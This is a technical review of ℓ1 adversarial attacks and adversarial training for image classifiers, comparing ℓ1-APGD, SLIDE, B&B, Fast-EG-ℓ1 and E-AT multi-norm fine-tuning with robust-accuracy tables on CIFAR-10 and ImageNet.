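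A second variant uses several radii. Croce and Hein expect the points with the highest loss to lie on low-dimensional faces of the permitted set, such as its edges and corners, which are hard to find from within the set. These points are in the interior of a larger ball, so the variant spends the first 30% of its iterations in a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% in one of radius 2ε and the last 40% in the actual ball of radius ε. Between stages, it projects the result onto the smaller set. Only the last stage is certain to produce permitted images, but the earlier stages give it a starting point with a high loss. Croce and Hein use this variant for evaluation and the single-radius version for training.

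### Results against SLIDE and B&B

The main test covered 12 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 12, with 1,000 test images and 100 iterations per attack. Besides SLIDE, it included B&B, an attack by Brendel and colleagues that starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong. The table shows robust accuracy for seven of the networks, where ℓ1-APGD used its multi-radius form and cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Trained for | SLIDE | B&B | ℓ1-APGD |
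|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein's own, trained with ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1 | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| Madaan and colleagues (2021) | Three norms | 56.1% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| Maini and colleagues, MSD | Three norms | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| Augustin and colleagues (2020) | ℓ2 | 48.8% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| Rice and colleagues (2020) | ℓ2 | 32.3% | 35.2% | 27.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | ℓ∞ | 19.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% |
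| Xiao and colleagues (2020) | ℓ∞ | 33.3% | 72.6% | 41.4% |

ℓ1-APGD was the strongest attack on 11 of the 12 networks. On those 11, it left 1.4 to 11.7 points less accuracy than SLIDE and 0.5 to 8.1 points less than B&B. Most of these gains are much larger than APGD's typical gain over well-tuned PGD under ℓ∞. The exception was Xiao and colleagues' network, which masks its gradients. An ℓ1 version of the black-box Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 20.2%.

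Croce and Hein reran SLIDE on the same 11 networks with five sparsity levels between 0.1% and 10%, and ℓ1-APGD still beat the best of the five, so a bad setting does not fully explain why SLIDE lost. The default of 1% was best on eight networks, 3% on three and 0.1% on one, so a SLIDE user would have to tune the level for each network. On the two networks where Croce and Hein tracked the loss, ℓ1-APGD did better in 25 iterations than the older ℓ1-PGD attacks did in 100.

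B&B came closer when every attack had about 1,000 iterations. ℓ1-APGD, with half its runs on cross-entropy and half on targeted DLR, was the best single attack or tied for best on 10 networks. B&B matched it on two and beat it on one, by 0.4 points. But B&B is much slower. It took 149 seconds to run 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while ℓ1-APGD took 27 and SLIDE took 25.

### Adversarial training that collapses

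Before ℓ1-APGD, attempts to train on ℓ1 perturbations alone had produced poor results. Maini and colleagues reported that training with ℓ1-PGD caused severe gradient obfuscation and left a CIFAR-10 network with less than 8% robust accuracy at ε = 12. Another group found that its ℓ1-trained network had less than half the robust accuracy under the B&B attack that it had under PGD. Both groups got better ℓ1 robustness by training on several norms at once.

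Croce and Hein saw this failure when they trained a network with ten-step SLIDE. At first the network was robust to both SLIDE and a 100-iteration run of ℓ1-APGD. Around iteration 4,000 of training, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to nearly zero on both training and test images, while it remained robust to SLIDE. This is catastrophic overfitting. Like the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM, this one was robust to its training attack but not to a stronger one, even though its training attack took ten steps instead of one.

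Training with ten-step ℓ1-APGD for 100 epochs did not collapse. The resulting PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small network, had 87.1% clean accuracy and 60.3% robust accuracy under an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack. The next best network, a larger one by Madaan and colleagues, had 51.9% robust accuracy, but it had been trained for three norms. Croce and Hein knew of no earlier work that aimed at ℓ1 robustness alone. The 8.4-point lead therefore reflects the narrower goal as well as the better attack.

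A comparison with SLIDE is more informative about the attack. When Croce and Hein let SLIDE change 5% of the values per step instead of 1%, training no longer collapsed, but the network reached only about 50% robust accuracy, about ten points below the network trained with ℓ1-APGD. They attribute the shortfall to SLIDE being a weaker attack at that setting. The gap is much larger than in the ℓ∞ comparison on ImageNet.

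Croce and Hein hypothesize that ℓ1-PGD always produces perturbations of about the same sparsity, so the network is never trained on the rest of the permitted set and becomes robust only to perturbations of that sparsity. ℓ1-APGD varies the sparsity between images and during each run. They say they have no final explanation and leave a closer study to future work. Tramèr and Boneh had already noticed similar overfitting with a fixed sparsity, so they drew the sparsity at random, with 20 steps per attack.

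Training with ℓ1-APGD may be stable simply because the attack starts with denser steps, and the adaptive rules may only add robustness. For training, Croce and Hein lowered the attack's initial share of changed values from 20% to 5%, the same share at which training with SLIDE stopped collapsing. Running ℓ1-APGD with its sparsity fixed at 1% and at 5% would test this explanation.

They also found a sign that their network had overfitted slightly to APGD. Five attacks from outside AutoAttack, counted together, reduced its accuracy to 59.7%, 0.6 points below AutoAttack's result. On most of the other networks, AutoAttack was at least as strong as the five combined, with less than half the computation. The evidence is weak, though, because 0.6 points is six of the 1,000 test images, and AutoAttack also fell short by 0.7 points on a network by Xu and Yang that was not trained with APGD. At the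 smaller radius of 8, both results for the APGD-trained network were 70.6%.

### A later explanation and a cheaper method

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against ℓ1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, find catastrophic overfitting more likely under ℓ1 than under ℓ2 or ℓ∞. They attribute it to coordinate descent, the practice of changing only the pixels with the largest gradients. This strongly biases the attack towards sparse perturbations, and a network that overfits to them becomes vulnerable to denser ones. Their explanation supports Croce and Hein's hypothesis and makes it more specific by identifying which part of the permitted set the training attack explores too little. It also fits the observation that training with SLIDE stopped collapsing when the attack's steps became denser.

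Their method, Fast-EG-ℓ1, takes a single step along the full gradient, as an ℓ2 attack would, and then projects onto an ℓ1 ball:

δ ← P( δ + √ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ )

The training ball has twice the radius used for testing. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 12, the training radius is 24 and the step has Euclidean length 3.46. When Jiang and colleagues trained with the test radius, robust accuracy was 38.15%. It rose to 50.27% with twice that radius and fell to 48.10% with three times. The larger ball may help partly because the projection subtracts the same λ from every displacement. A larger radius means a smaller λ, which leaves more pixels changed.

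APGD still trained the more robust network, but it took almost four times as long:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (ε = 12) | Hours | CIFAR-100 (ε = 6) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 55.77% | 2.58 | 42.18% | 2.58 |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 | 50.27% | 0.67 | 38.03% | 0.67 |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 | 36.46% | 1.05 |
| FGSM with a random start | 36.29% | 0.76 | 33.23% | 0.71 |

The comparison does not show whether APGD is worth the extra time at an equal budget, for instance with two or three steps instead of many. On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with larger images, Jiang and colleagues report 46.74% for Fast-EG-ℓ1 after 22 hours but give no figure for APGD.

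Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against ℓ0 Bounded Perturbations*, also trace catastrophic overfitting to the choice of pixels. They study ℓ0 attacks, which limit only how many values change, and find that one-step attacks choose poor locations. Using several radii helps somewhat.

### One norm per batch

Robustness in one norm often does not carry over to another, and it carries over least between ℓ∞ and ℓ1. A network meant to withstand several kinds of perturbation must resist every perturbation in the union of the norm balls. Its robust accuracy in the union is the share of images it still classifies correctly after the attacks in every norm, so it can be no higher than its robust accuracy in its weakest norm.

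Researchers have proposed several ways to train for the union of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1:

- MAX, by Tramèr and Boneh, runs one attack per norm and trains on whichever perturbation reaches the highest loss. It is closest to the min-max objective but costs nearly three times as much as training on one norm.
- AVG, also theirs, runs the same three attacks and trains on all the results, so that no computed perturbation goes to waste.
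- MSD, by Maini and colleagues, runs one attack but tries a step in each norm at every iteration and keeps the best. The three steps share one gradient, so the cost is roughly double.
- SAT, by Madaan and colleagues, picks one norm at random for each batch and costs no more than ordinary adversarial training.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduces extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), which also uses one norm per batch but leaves out ℓ2.

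Their reason for omitting ℓ2 is geometric. With the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the largest ℓ2 ball that fits into the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls has a radius of about 0.22, less than half the usual 0.5. But a linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. If every point of both balls is on the correct side, so is every weighted average of those points. The classifier is therefore also robust on the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both balls. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull has a radius of about

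√(ε₁ · ε∞) = √(12 · 8/255) ≈ 0.61

which is more than 0.5. So for a linear classifier, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness guarantee ℓ2 robustness at the usual radius.

For neural networks this is only a conjecture, but a plausible one, because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. Croce and Hein tested it by training with pairs of radii that all had the same product. This kept the radius calculated from the hull constant, while the radius calculated from the union alone varied from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks' ℓ2 robustness was similar throughout, as expected from the hull argument.

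E-AT also picks the norm for each batch at random, with probability proportional to a running average of the training error under that norm's attack. If the averages are 90% for ℓ1 and 50% for ℓ∞, it picks ℓ1 with probability 64%. Each average uses only the batches that received that attack, so no extra attacks are needed. In longer training from random weights, alternating between the norms already works well.

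### Fine-tuning a robust network

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so Croce and Hein start from networks that are already robust in one norm. On CIFAR-10 they fine-tune for three epochs with ten APGD steps. On ImageNet they use a single epoch, with five steps for ℓ∞ and 15 for ℓ1, because the ℓ1 search needs more iterations there.

The table compares E-AT with the other methods on a PreAct ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning started from a network with 48.1% robust accuracy under ℓ∞ but only 7.7% under ℓ1 and in the union.

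| Method | Union, after 3 epochs of fine-tuning | Seconds per epoch | Union, full training from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 41.0% | 161 | 40.4% |
| AVG | 40.6% | 479 | 40.1% |
| MAX | 42.2% | 466 | 44.0% |
| MSD | 42.6% | 306 | 43.9% |
| E-AT | 42.2% | 160 | 42.4% |

In fine-tuning, the differences between MAX, MSD and E-AT are no larger than the variation between random seeds, which was 0.8 points for E-AT. E-AT is therefore the obvious choice, because it needs only a third to a half of the computation. With full training, MAX and MSD lead E-AT by about 1.5 points, so their more thorough search for the worst perturbation helps somewhat if the extra computation is available.

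Larger networks gained even more from fine-tuning. Three epochs raised the union robustness of a WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues, which had been among the most robust ℓ∞ networks, from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its ℓ2 robustness rose from 66.9% to 78.2%, while its ℓ∞ robustness fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised the union robustness of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7% and lowered its clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.0%. Fine-tuning an ordinary, non-robust network gave low clean accuracy and uncompetitive robustness.

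Fine-tuning can also shift a network's robustness from one norm to another. Three epochs of ℓ1 training brought the same WideResNet to 70.2% ℓ1 robustness, 9.9 points above the ResNet-18 from *Mind the Box*, though the WideResNet is much larger and was trained with extra data. Its ℓ∞ robustness fell to 33.9%, about half its original value.

Croce and Hein measured these robust accuracies with only the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, to save computation on large networks. They had found those two sufficient for adversarially trained networks, but they therefore used APGD for both training and testing. A separate experiment with unrelated attacks provides some reassurance. They tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on eight kinds of perturbation absent from training, including patches, frames, fog and snow. The E-AT network classified 15.9% of images correctly under all eight, compared with at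 most 8.6% for networks trained on a single norm.

### The numbers from the Muon study

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, which trains with ten-step APGD, also uses one norm per batch. The study compares weight optimisers, the algorithms that update the network's weights, and not attacks, but its results also show the effect of the choice of norms. These are its figures for a PreActResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser:

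| Norms used in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 78.60% | 45.81% | 58.20% | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| ℓ2 | 87.58% | 25.91% | 65.53% | 25.00% | 20.52% |
| ℓ1 | 84.08% | 17.10% | 59.15% | 53.05% | 17.10% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 79.21% | 40.84% | 64.86% | 52.15% | 40.37% |

Adding ℓ1 to ℓ∞ training lowered ℓ∞ robustness by five points and raised ℓ1 robustness by 44 points, with no loss of clean accuracy. Under ℓ2 attacks, the network trained on both norms was within 0.7 points of the ℓ2-trained one, although it had never trained on ℓ2 perturbations, which supports the convex hull argument. Adding the second norm took almost no extra time. A larger network, WRN-34-20, needed 51 hours and 59 minutes for both norms and 51 hours and 47 minutes for ℓ∞ alone.

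The figures come from the best saved version of each network, chosen by ℓ∞ robustness on a small validation subset. According to the paper, this selection may bias the figures. The union robustness of the network trained on both norms fell from 40.37% to 35.07% by the end of training. Changing the optimiser made less difference than adding the second norm. The best union robustness was 39.27% with Muon, which balances the size of each weight update across directions, and 36.53% with AdamW.

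One result suggests that training with APGD does not rule out a collapse in ℓ1 robustness. When WRN-34-20 was trained on both norms with Muon, its ℓ1 robustness fell from 47.68% at the best checkpoint to 11.10% at the end, while its ℓ∞ robustness fell by two points and its ℓ2 robustness rose slightly. The same network lost 3.4 points under ℓ1 when trained with SGD and none with AdamW. A 37-point fall in one norm alone looks more like the catastrophic overfitting that Croce and Hein saw with SLIDE than like robust overfitting, which is how the paper treats it. Testing the final Muon network against the ten-step attack used in its training would help settle the question, since high accuracy against that attack would point to catastrophic overfitting.
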